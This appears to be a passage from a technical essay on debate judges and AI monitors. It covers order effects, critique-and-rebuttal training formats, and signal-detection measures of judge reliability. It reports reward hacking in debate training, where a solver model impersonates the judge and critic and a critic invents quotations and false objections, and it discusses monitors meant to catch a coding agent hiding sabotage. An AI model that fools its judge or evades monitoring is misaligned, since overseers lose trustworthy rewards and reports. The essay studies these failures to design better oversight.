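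They also report that models were much worse at sticking to "none of the above" when the options came one at a time, with an average drop of 32.4 points on MedQA. But the baseline in their table is the models' accuracy when the right answer was available, which is a different task. The switching rates are better evidence. GPT-5.2 was highly selective on MedQA, but on harder cases from medical journals it accepted 20.1% of wrong suggestions, and GPT-4o accepted 53.0%. An interim verdict of "neither side has shown it yet" may therefore do little to protect a judge from the next bad argument.

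### Silent listening and conversation

BayesBench includes a condition closer to a judge that only listens, in which models received a story in segments, with a neutral acknowledgement after each. In the other condition, a simulated user told the same story in conversation and the model replied as an adviser. The stories included 100 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they had been in the wrong. Samanta and colleagues compared the models' beliefs with the community's verdicts.

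In conversation, models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault, especially early on. One poster had apologised, and a small model assured them that they had done nothing wrong. That reassurance stayed in the conversation. By the end, the models' errors were larger when the poster was at fault and smaller when the poster wasn't. These changes largely cancelled out, except in two Qwen models that became less accurate overall. For most models, then, talking to the poster mainly made them less inclined to find the poster at fault, and had little effect on how well they distinguished posters who were at fault from those who weren't.

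Conversation was more harmful in a medical task, where models judged how urgently a patient needed care. Even when patients described their symptoms accurately, five of the seven models gave the correct urgency level a probability 5.4 to 17.3 percentage points lower. The two largest models showed no clear change.

The simulated user reworded each segment, so the two conditions differ in wording as well as in the model's replies. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the harm came from the replies. The coin task has no rewording, but the smaller models' trajectories still differed visibly depending on whether the flips came in one prompt or in separate turns. The difference shrank in larger models.

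### The same evidence in a different order

The evidence-position test described earlier, which moved one strong item among neutral ones, found primacy in four of seven set-ups. The next table shows the effect in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which 10 decibans multiply the odds by 10. The last column shows what a belief of 50% would become if the item came first instead of later.

| Model | Effect of coming first (decibans) | A belief of 50% becomes |
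|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | +0.69 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | +0.20 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 (not significant) | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0, reasoning | −0.27 | 48.4% |

The three Ibis0 models are trained versions of Qwen3-30B, so all four cases of primacy come from one base model. Neither of the two frontier models showed primacy, and Claude Opus 5 slightly favoured later positions. Letting a model reason before answering lowered the first-place advantage by about half a deciban in both Qwen3-30B and Ibis0.

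The way a model combined opposing evidence often mattered more than the position of the evidence. The experimenters gave models a supporting item, a matching opposing item, and then both together, averaging the results over the two orders. The effect of the pair should equal the sum of the separate effects, but it differed by 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6-sol, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 7.54 for Qwen3-30B without reasoning. A difference of 7.54 decibans changes the odds almost sixfold. A designer therefore can't predict a judge's response to a debate from its response to each side alone.

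Order had more varied effects when observations accumulated. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave language models points on an unknown curve and asked them to predict the rest. The models saw the same points with the most informative first, with the least informative first, or in random order. A conventional statistical model ended with the same beliefs whatever the order, but the language models could end with different ones.

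The models' confidence, measured by the probability they assigned to their own answers, typically fell and then recovered. It fell earlier when the most informative points came first. When the least informative came first, the models stayed confident for longer while receiving little useful information. This complicates the suggestion by Irving and colleagues that polling can show whether a debate is converging, because a steady belief may only mean that nobody has yet presented the important evidence.

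Cheng and colleagues gave models trial evidence over three rounds, starting with the items that favoured either the prosecution or the defence, and found that the models were partly insensitive to the order. Each round also included the evidence from earlier rounds, which may have helped because the models didn't have to rely on their earlier conclusions.

### Does the belief-adjustment model fit?

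Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model predicts recency for a short series of complex items, such as the ten laboratory results in the position test. Qwen3-30B showed primacy instead. Their table does predict primacy for a short series of simple items with one final response, but it's hard to call the gene-expression results simple.

The formula also doesn't easily produce primacy here. In the evaluation form, neutral items leave the judge's belief unchanged, so the position of the strong item shouldn't matter. In the estimation form, neutral items pull the belief back towards the middle. Suppose the judge starts at 0.5 with both sensitivities at 1, the strong item is worth 0.9 and the neutral ones are worth 0.5. The judge ends at 0.70 if the strong item comes last and almost exactly 0.50 if it comes first, which is a large recency effect.

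The version with a single adjustment at the end can produce primacy if early items get more weight. A model that reads everything in one prompt could weight early items this way, but the formula would then describe the result without explaining it.

The step-by-step version has trouble explaining the coin task, where the larger models' beliefs tended to move towards 1 for one coin and towards 0 for another. If heads and tails are equally strong evidence in opposite directions and the judge is equally sensitive to both, the formula predicts beliefs that hover around the coins' true biases, 0.75 and 0.25. Unequal sensitivities would shift both beliefs in the same direction, so they wouldn't produce this pattern either.

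The discounting rule that Kawada and Kellis fitted predicts that later messages count for more. The position test doesn't refute this, because it put all the items in one prompt. Models might favour recent material across messages but weigh all the material more evenly within a single prompt. To test this, a researcher would have to present the same conflicting items in one prompt and in separate messages, using both orders each time.

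### Restating the evidence before the verdict

Laban and colleagues gave models information in pieces and tested two ways of repeating it. In one, a final message restated everything. In the other, each new message also repeated all the earlier pieces. The table shows average scores on four tasks.

| Condition | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
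| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Each message repeats the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss. The models still scored 14 to 18 points lower than when the same list was the only message, presumably because their earlier attempts remained in the conversation. It is therefore better to collect the material outside the judge's conversation and put it all into a fresh input when the verdict is due. Laban and colleagues thought a final restatement unrealistic for chatbots, because there is no way to know which of a user's messages will be the last, but whoever runs a debate usually knows when it will end.

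A designer should ask for interim verdicts only if they are needed, and can get them from copies of the conversation. In an interactive debate, the fresh input should still include any questions the judge asked, because the debaters' answers may make no sense without them.

The sentence that introduces each piece of evidence should be the same for both sides. Jhang found that models' beliefs moved less when a statement began with "Someone said that" than when it was introduced as something the model had learned. The difference ranged from 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points in the 13 set-ups where it was clear.

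### When the judge can't wait

Some judges have to decide before all the evidence is in. For example, a monitor that watches a coding agent is useful only if it can report sabotage while the agent is still working. The designer can still keep the monitor's earlier verdicts out of its later inputs. At each check, the system gives a fresh judge the task and the complete log so far, and ordinary software records the earlier scores.

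A judge that checks an agent's log as it grows rereads the earlier steps each time. If the agent takes 100 steps and the judge checks after each one, the judge reads 5,050 steps in total. Checking every ten steps reduces this to 550 but can delay detection by up to nine steps. More checks also create more chances for false alarms. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 63% over 100 checks and 10% over ten. The real difference is probably smaller because successive checks read much of the same log.

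Eventually the log may be too long for a monitor to reread. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to update a compact memory as information arrived, instead of consulting the whole history. The models trained only on school mathematics problems, but they also improved on harder mathematics and on questions about long documents. They even outperformed models trained on full histories when both received the full history. A monitor's memory should contain what the agent did and where to find it in the log, because a suspicion score alone would give the next check no evidence to re-examine.

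Training can also make a model better at using a divided conversation as it stands. Lin and colleagues trained a model to answer after a divided conversation as it would answer the complete instruction. Its accuracy on mathematics problems given in pieces rose from 65.9% to 82.5%, compared with 90.2% for complete instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that a similar self-training method recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance on a mathematics task. Every piece in these tasks was true and relevant, whereas a monitor has to pick out a few suspicious actions from a long, mostly harmless log, possibly written by an agent that is trying to hide them.

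## Ordering solution, critique and rebuttal in training

A critique has to come after the solution it refers to, just as a monitor has to read an agent's actions in the order they happen. A designer therefore can't swap the solution and critique to cancel out position bias, as they could with two independent answers. But the designer can still determine who speaks last by deciding how many replies to allow. Bob has the last word if the exchange ends with his critique of Alice's solution, and Alice has it if she is allowed a rebuttal.

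A judge's bias toward the last speaker can do more damage when the verdict is used as a training reward than in a single judgment, because training changes what the speakers write.

### How training enlarges a small effect

Suppose that when Alice's solution is correct, Bob usually agrees with it, but 1% of the time he invents an objection. Because nobody answers the objection, it wins him 5 percentage points more of the judge's votes than agreeing would. In a simple model of training, each step multiplies the odds that he invents an objection by exp(0.05), or about 1.05. The odds start at 1 to 99, are even after 92 steps and reach 99 to 1 after 184. Testing the judge on Bob's original critiques would not have revealed the problem, because the invented objections changed only one vote in 2,000.

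A fixed advantage for the last speaker can do little harm. Suppose the judge accepts a correct solution with log-odds of +2 and a wrong one with log-odds of −2, and Bob speaks last, which shifts both log-odds in his favour by the same amount.

| Bob's advantage (log-odds) | Judge accepts a correct solution | Judge accepts a wrong solution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 76 points |
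| 1 | 73% | 5% | 68 points |
| 4 | 12% | 0.2% | 12 points |
| 6 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8 points |

Alice learns from the difference in score between correct and wrong solutions. Many training algorithms compare several solutions to the same question, so she learns nothing from a penalty that lowers all their scores equally. An advantage of 1 reduces the difference only slightly. With an advantage of 6, correct solutions lose almost as often as wrong ones, and random variation in the votes can hide the remaining difference. The danger is that Bob starts near the top of this table and learns to write critiques that move the judge towards the bottom.

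### Three formats and one reward

Kenton and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained models in three formats. The same model, roughly as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice and Bob under different prompts. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept frozen so that it never adapted to the debaters. The judge alone could solve about 66% of the problems, which resembled those in a US mathematics competition. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

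| Format | What the judge reads | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| A | Alice's solution | Alice |
| AB | Solution, then Bob's critique | Bob |
| ABA | Solution, critique, then Alice's rebuttal | Alice |

In every format, the judge cast eight independent votes on whether Alice's original final answer was correct. Alice's reward, *r*, was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was 1 − *r*. If she won six votes, she received 0.75 and he received 0.25. This is a constant-sum reward, meaning Bob can gain only what Alice loses. In ABA, Alice's rebuttal received the same *r* as her solution. The researchers used the answer key only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers.

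The reward gives Bob no reason to admit that a solution is correct. He probably gets nothing for confirming it, while a false objection that wins one vote in eight gets him 0.125. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions.

Rewarding Bob when the judge reaches the correct verdict, rather than when Bob wins, would require knowing the correct answers and may still not be enough. When Kenton and colleagues tried this with fixed solutions, Bob improved only slowly. In a separate run, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge.

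In their post about the work, Kenton and colleagues argue that Bob can lie without defeating the purpose of the debate. Developers would deploy only Alice's first response and discard the rest, so the debate only needs to produce verdicts that teach her to solve problems.

The same standard applies to Alice's rebuttal. Suppose that without a rebuttal, correct solutions get a reward of 0.6 and wrong ones get 0.2. A rebuttal that raises these rewards to 0.85 and 0.3 helps Alice learn because it widens the gap from 0.4 to 0.55. A rebuttal that raises them to 0.85 and 0.7 makes Alice win far more often but narrows the gap to 0.15.

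### Checking whether the judge still works

Alice's reward can rise because her solutions get better or because she gets better at fooling the judge. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues compared the verdicts with the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are correct scores 0. The table shows invented results for 1,000 solutions, of which 700 are correct.

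| State of the judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working fairly well | 630 of 700 | 90 of 300 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Fooled by Alice | 690 of 700 | 270 of 300 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Fooled by Bob | 210 of 700 | 15 of 300 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The MCC falls when either debater fools the judge. Accuracy is less informative here because a judge that accepted everything would still be right 70% of the time.

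Kenton and colleagues use a falling MCC as their sign of reward hacking. MCC can also fall because the model has stopped making obvious mistakes, leaving only subtle ones that any judge would find harder to catch. The evidence for reward hacking is stronger when the accuracy of Alice's solutions falls too.

### What the critique added

With format A, the judge's MCC fell, and Alice's accuracy peaked and then declined while her reward kept rising. With format AB, the judge's MCC held up much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

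| Training | Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set |
|---|---|
| A | 72.6% |
| AB | 74.7% |
| Rewards from the answer key | 77.3% |

The critique recovered about 45% of the gap between format A and training with the answer key. That gain is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up as training continued. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks to stop training then. When the judge compared pairs of solutions without a critic, reward hacking developed faster than in format A.

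The transcripts show that Alice learned to impersonate the judge and Bob when nobody answered her. About 30% of the way through training with format A, some 90% of her solutions contained such remarks. In one problem, a secretary has typed the eighth of nine letters by lunchtime, and the solver must count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice assumed that the ninth letter was still to come and added approving comments in the names of Bob and the judge. The real judge accepted her wrong answer. A real Bob could have pointed out in one sentence that the ninth letter might already have been typed.

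In an AB transcript, Alice found the minimum of an expression by assuming one quantity could reach a certain lower limit. Bob explained in fewer than 100 words that it couldn't. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled against her.

Some features of the experiment favour AB. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training with two players stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. By any given step, she had therefore had less opportunity to learn to fool the judge than in format A. These features probably don't fully explain the difference, because when the researchers matched earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other, Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and her accuracy didn't collapse afterwards. Training format A at the lower learning rate would show how much of the difference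 remains.

They put the probability that AB had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison is based on three runs of A and four of AB.

### What a rebuttal added

In preliminary runs with the standard judge, ABA was no better than AB. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. With this judge, MCC held up best with ABA, then AB, then A, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With ABA, the weakened judge produced accuracy nearly as high as the standard judge had with AB.

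Bob's behaviour suggests why. With the weakened judge in AB, he routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Alice could easily have exposed these inventions, but AB gave her no turn to reply. In ABA she had one, which she also used to write in capital letters and make accusations against Bob, but the judge's brief verdicts focused more on the mathematics.

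One ABA transcript shows that a rebuttal can succeed with very little content. Alice had correctly solved a pair of equations. Bob named no error and only urged the judge to examine her use of a derivative. She replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge ruled for her. The verdict was right, but Alice could have written much the same reply if she had made a mistake.

AB and ABA also differ in more than the number of turns. Only the ABA judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore who spoke last, and it also included a warning that Alice would defend her solution even if it was wrong. The training method trained one randomly chosen turn from each exchange. Bob's critique was therefore trained about half the time in AB but only a third of the time in ABA, so by any given step he had practiced bluffing less in ABA. A designer could test these explanations by using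 the same judge instructions in both formats and comparing them after equal training of each turn.

ABA also gives Alice both a reply and the last word. In an ABAB format, she would keep her reply but Bob would speak last. If the judge performed as well with ABAB as with ABA, that would suggest that Alice's reply had helped, rather than her speaking last.

### Why the critic took over

All these results depend on a limit on critique length. Without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. According to the team's post, Alice's accuracy then collapsed. We would expect this if correct solutions had begun to lose almost as often as wrong ones.

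The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them. All three kept the game balanced and gave similar peak accuracy, though at 150 words Bob was more aggressive and occasionally dominated. But even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

The paper attributes Bob's takeover to the judge's preference for longer text. The post points to a different advantage, that Bob reads Alice's solution before writing and can adapt his critique to it, while she has to prepare for any critique he might make. Bob also had the last word. Under the word limits he kept both of these advantages but mostly failed to take over, so they weren't sufficient by themselves. Length may still have worked only in combination with them, since a long critique can raise a dozen objections that nobody answers in AB.

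A researcher could separate the effect of length from the effect of having the last word by adding a stage in which Alice and Bob each write a short closing statement after the critique, without seeing the other's. Training would then have to cover all four combinations.

| | Critique of up to 150 words | Critique of any length |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange ends with the critique | Bob mostly doesn't take over | Bob takes over |
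| Both sides add closing statements | To be tested | To be tested |

If Bob still dominates with long critiques and closing statements, length can distort the judge's decisions even when he doesn't have the last word. If he doesn't, the long critiques were probably winning because they went unanswered. Showing the judge the closing statements in both orders would also measure the effect of being read last.

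An easier test would lengthen finished critiques without adding objections and ask the judge for new verdicts. This would show whether the judge prefers longer text, but not how Bob would learn to use the extra space.

### A single critique or a full exchange?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested the value of later replies on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, without training any models. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a critic read it and decided whether to agree. In the full debate, the two then exchanged speeches in simultaneous turns. In a shorter version, the judge saw only the proposed answer and the critic's opening.

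They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. In three pairs, the full debate raised the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, in which the proposer argued alone. The critic's opening produced all of this improvement. Verdicts with and without the later speeches agreed 94% to 99% of the time.

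Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. The judges in the three successful pairs accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than with consultancy. Accepting wrong answers is particularly harmful in training because it rewards faulty work.

In the other two pairs, debate made no difference with or without rebuttals. The critics there were no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges often summarised the critic's opinion without checking it. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, had checked the answer itself in 82% of those after consultancy, but in only 31% after a full debate and 16% after the critic's opening alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate succeeds only if the judge has a minimum level of ability.

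This seems to conflict with the finding that a weakened judge gained most from a rebuttal. The critics may explain the difference. The untrained critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers and seldom invented faults in correct ones, so a rebuttal had few false objections to correct. Bob, however, had learned to invent faults when trained against a weakened judge. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to verdicts on untrained debaters, so it isn't grounds for ruling out rebuttals in training.

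Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training by selecting among finished texts. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. It then favoured the solutions that the judge scored highest, and could separately favour the critiques and rebuttals that worked best for their side. Choosing the best of a larger sample puts more pressure on the judge, much as longer training does.

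On programming problems, solutions selected by the judge's score alone won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critique reversed the fall in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on visual puzzles. On proofs written for the proof checker Lean, however, a rebuttal made Alice win more often but lowered her accuracy. This is the harmful case described earlier, in which a rebuttal rescues too many wrong solutions. The main experiment covered only 28 questions, and its judge answered yes or no without reasoning first, so the size and even the direction of these effects could change with a better judge.

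Arcadia Alignment also tested whether extra text explained the gains by letting Alice think for as long as the longest debate transcript. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles. But the test changed how much Alice wrote before answering, not how much the judge read after her solution, so it doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of having the last word.

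Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debates with a frozen critic did no better than format A, which suggests that a developer needs to train the critic, even though selecting stronger critiques had no clear effect on accuracy. Selection can find only what a model already writes fairly often, but training can gradually teach Alice a trick that was very rare at first, and a frozen critic can't learn to expose it.

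Training the critic also risks teaching it to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the critic learned to exploit a weaker judge with spurious objections, yet the solutions still became more accurate. This can happen because Alice can keep learning as long as correct solutions win more often than wrong ones, so rising accuracy alone is poor evidence that the judge is still reliable. The experiments also differ in difficulty. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

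### How a few wrong verdicts can mislead a learner

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied how much a learner can learn when it sees only a judge's verdicts and never the true answers. In each round, the learner receives a question and proposes an answer, two debaters argue about it, and the judge gives a verdict.

Let *d* be the largest number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner can make with a perfect judge. If the judge is wrong in *k* rounds, there are problems on which every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. Lechner and colleagues also found a randomised method that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average, so the average number of mistakes need not grow faster than *k* × *d*.

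In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the answer after each round. If *k* of those answers are wrong, a good method makes about *k* mistakes plus a number that grows more slowly than *k*. If 1% of the answers are wrong, the method's long-run error rate approaches 1%. In a hard debate problem, the learner's error rate can stay at a multiple of the judge's error rate, and that multiple grows with *d*.

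A simple case based on one of their examples shows how this happens. Suppose every question in a series has the same answer, either yes or no. Each question allows four possible debates, and exactly one misleads the judge, but the learner can't tell which. The judge is right three times in four, so the learner soon works out the answer.

Now suppose that in a random 100 of the first 300 rounds, the judge gives the wrong answer whatever the debaters say. It is right in three-quarters of the other 200, so 150 of its 300 verdicts are correct. Verdicts that are right only half the time give a learner no information about the correct answers, so it can only guess and will make about 150 mistakes.

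These are worst cases, in which the errors fall where they do the most harm. An imperfect judge doesn't always cause this much damage, since Alice's accuracy rose in the Google DeepMind experiments even though her judge made mistakes. The errors in the example are harmful because they all favour the same wrong answer. In AB, Bob speaks last and always argues that Alice is wrong, so a judge that favours the last speaker also errs in one direction, and collecting more verdicts won't average the errors out.

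Lechner and colleagues also question whether the debaters should be opponents. They constructed a problem on which opposed debaters can lead the learner to the wrong answer in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to find the truth allow at most one mistake. In their model, a correct solution with the right supporting arguments can't lose, whatever the critic replies. That guarantee fails if the judge gives way to an invented objection, and a constant-sum reward then encourages the critic to keep inventing them.

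## Testing whether a change of format helps

A change of format can make a judge better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones, or it can just make the judge more likely to accept objections. Either effect can raise accuracy in a test, depending on how often the objections in that test are right. To distinguish the two effects, a designer has to keep the arguments fixed, change one thing at a time, and count wrong objections accepted separately from right objections rejected.

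### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a designer wants to know whether a judge should get Alice's defence of the averaging function and Bob's attack on it in one input or in two messages. Alice and Bob each write one argument without seeing the other's. The designer saves both arguments and uses them with two versions of the function, only one of which fails on an empty list. A judge that always sides with the objection will get one version right and the other wrong.

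The judge then sees every combination of the two versions of the code, two reading orders and two formats, making eight judgments for each dispute. The true side comes first half the time, so a preference for one position can't be mistaken for accuracy.

A comparison of the two formats has to keep everything else the same, including the model, its settings, the labels on the arguments and the instruction to reason before answering. In the turn-by-turn condition, a fixed acknowledgement can replace the judge's reply to the first message, and the judge gives its verdict only after the second. A separate experiment can keep the two messages but ask for a verdict after each. Another can test a judge that has already given one of the answers itself.

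To test the effect of what each debater sees before writing, the designer can't use fixed texts and has to generate debates in each arrangement. Each question needs several debates per arrangement, because a single draft may be unusually good or bad. The designer keeps the questions, models, instructions and word limits the same, and presents all the debates to the judge in the same way.

As with a swap test, the designer should also run the judge twice on some of the inputs without changing anything, to see how many verdicts change by chance.

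### Discrimination and criterion

The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014), a review of eyewitness research, uses a hearing test to explain why two kinds of error need two measures. Some people say they heard a tone only when they are certain, while others say so whenever they think they might have. The second group detects more of the real tones but also reports more tones that never sounded, even if both groups hear equally well. Discrimination is how well a person hears, and the criterion is how readily the person says yes.

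For a judge that faces an objection to its answer, saying yes means changing the answer. Let *H* be the share of wrong answers it changes and *F* the share of right answers it changes. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, measures discrimination by *d*′ (d-prime) and the criterion by *c*:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The theory assumes that each objection leaves the judge with an impression of its strength, and that the judge changes its answer when this impression passes a threshold. *d*′ is the distance between the average impressions left by right and wrong objections. *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive *c* means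 the judge is biased towards keeping its answer, and a negative *c* means it is biased towards changing it.

Kim and Khashabi published the rates needed to calculate *d*′ and *c* for both follow-up challenges and side-by-side comparisons. After a follow-up, GPT-4.1 changed 49.0% of its wrong answers and 23.5% of its right ones. The z values are −0.025 and −0.722, so *d*′ is 0.70 and *c* is 0.37. Side by side, the rates were 39.7% and 13.4%, which give a *d*′ of 0.85 and a *c* of 0.68. The table shows the same calculation for all eight models.

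| Model | d′, follow-up | d′, side by side | c, follow-up | c, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.43 | 0.48 | −0.64 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.68 | −1.12 | −0.17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.87 | 0.79 | −0.43 | 0.26 |
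| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.93 | −0.83 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.19 | 0.19 |

As the persuasion rates suggested, *c* was higher side by side for every model except GPT-4o mini. Discrimination rose for five models and fell for three, and its average hardly changed. The experiment was also too small to measure changes in discrimination for a single model. GPT-4.1 had about 328 disputes and Llama 4 Maverick about 348. If we treat the two settings as independent samples, the standard error of the difference in *d*′ is roughly 0.2 for each model, larger than GPT-4.1's gain of 0.15 or Maverick's loss of 0.08. The changes in *c*, 0.31 for GPT-4.1 and 0.68 for Maverick, are about three and seven times their standard errors. The format clearly changed these models' readiness to switch, but it remains uncertain whether it changed their judgment.

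The correction rate, which subtracts *F* from *H*, doesn't separate changes in *d*′ from changes in the criterion. Llama 3.3 70B's correction rate rose from 11.3 to 26.3 points when it saw the claims side by side, but most of that improvement came from the criterion. After a follow-up, the model changed nearly all its answers, so *H* and *F* were both close to 100%, which left little room for a gap between them. Had its *d*′ risen to 0.68 with the criterion unchanged, the correction rate would have reached only about 15 points.

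### Why accuracy depends on the mix of cases

A judge that is usually right has more correct answers it could change to wrong ones, so which format looks better can depend on the mix of cases. The next table applies Llama 4 Maverick's rates to three mixes of disputes, assuming, as in the experiment, that the objection is right whenever the first answer is wrong.

| First answers that were right | Final accuracy, follow-up | Final accuracy, side by side | Accuracy if the judge ignored objections |
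|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 59% | 20% |
| 50% | 66% | 65% | 50% |
| 80% | 56% | 71% | 80% |

A designer who tested only the last mix would conclude that the side-by-side format is 14 points better, and one who tested only the first would conclude the opposite. But Maverick's discrimination was, if anything, slightly worse in the side-by-side format. A test should therefore use the mix the judge will face in practice, or report both error rates so that readers can calculate accuracy for their own mix.

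With 80% of first answers right and a *d*′ of 0.87, the best threshold would have the judge change about 12% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. Its accuracy would be about 81%, compared with 80% if it ignored every objection. A larger gain would require better discrimination, from a stronger judge or better arguments.

The criterion is often easier to change than discrimination. If the judge reports a probability, the designer can require a higher one before accepting an objection. Recording probabilities also lets the designer compare formats more fully by plotting *H* against *F* at every threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each format. If one format's curve lies above the other's throughout, that format catches more errors for any given number of false alarms. This method only works with judges that use a range of probabilities.

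### How police line-ups became a test case

Psychologists have argued for decades over a similar comparison in police work. In a line-up, or identity parade, a witness looks for the culprit among a suspect and several fillers, people the police know to be innocent. In a simultaneous line-up, the witness sees all the faces together, while in a sequential one, the witness sees them one at a time and says yes or no to each. The results show how a change in witnesses' caution can be mistaken for a change in their accuracy, but they can't show which format suits an AI judge, because line-ups don't involve arguments.

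Lindsay and Wells proposed the sequential line-up in 1985. They thought witnesses who saw all the faces together might pick whoever looked most like the culprit, even when the culprit was absent, and that showing one face at a time would stop them from comparing faces. Early results seemed to support this. *Sequential Lineup Presentation* cites pooled studies with 2,753 participants in which the false positive rate fell from 45% with simultaneous line-ups to 20% with sequential ones. Correct identifications fell less, from 53% to 42%. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 30% of US jurisdictions adopted some form of the sequential line-up, as did Canada and the United Kingdom.

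Researchers at first compared the formats by the diagnosticity ratio, the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate of false ones. In the pooled studies it was 2.1 for sequential line-ups and 1.2 for simultaneous ones. The National Research Council explains that this ratio usually rises when witnesses become more cautious, even if their memory is no better. For example, in a yes-or-no decision with a *d*′ of 1 and *c* at 0, the hit rate is 69% and the false alarm rate 31%, a ratio of 2.2. Moving *c* to 1 lowers the rates to 31% and 7% but raises the ratio to 4.6. A witness who rarely picked anyone could therefore have a high ratio but identify few culprits.

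Kaesler and colleagues compared simultaneous and sequential line-ups by fitting models that separate witnesses' memory from their caution. They first reanalysed 22 older comparisons and found no significant difference in discrimination, which averaged 0.91 for simultaneous line-ups and 0.99 for sequential ones. Witnesses who saw a sequential line-up required more evidence before picking someone. The older studies were flawed, though, because they averaged fewer than 100 participants each and many of the sequential ones always put the culprit in certain positions.

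In their own experiment, 589 people watched a short video of a woman and then looked for her in a line-up of six. The computer chose the woman at random from a pool of 16, drew the fillers from the rest and randomised her position. The sequential line-up stopped as soon as the participant picked a face. Discrimination was almost the same in the two formats (1.83 for simultaneous, 1.89 for sequential), and participants were again more cautious in the sequential format.

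More recent results don't fit this account. In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, Wixted and Mickes (2025) analysed an experiment by Ayala and colleagues with 6,230 participants. Its sequential line-ups showed every face, even after the participant had picked one, as the police usually do. Discrimination was significantly higher with simultaneous line-ups (1.96) than with sequential ones (1.69). The following rates are calculated from the two experiments' published counts.

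| Experiment | Format | Culprit picked when present | Someone picked when culprit absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaesler and colleagues, stops at the first pick | Simultaneous | 71% | 57% |
| | Sequential | 58% | 43% |
| Ayala and colleagues, shows every face | Simultaneous | 64% | 40% |
| | Sequential | 56% | 42% |

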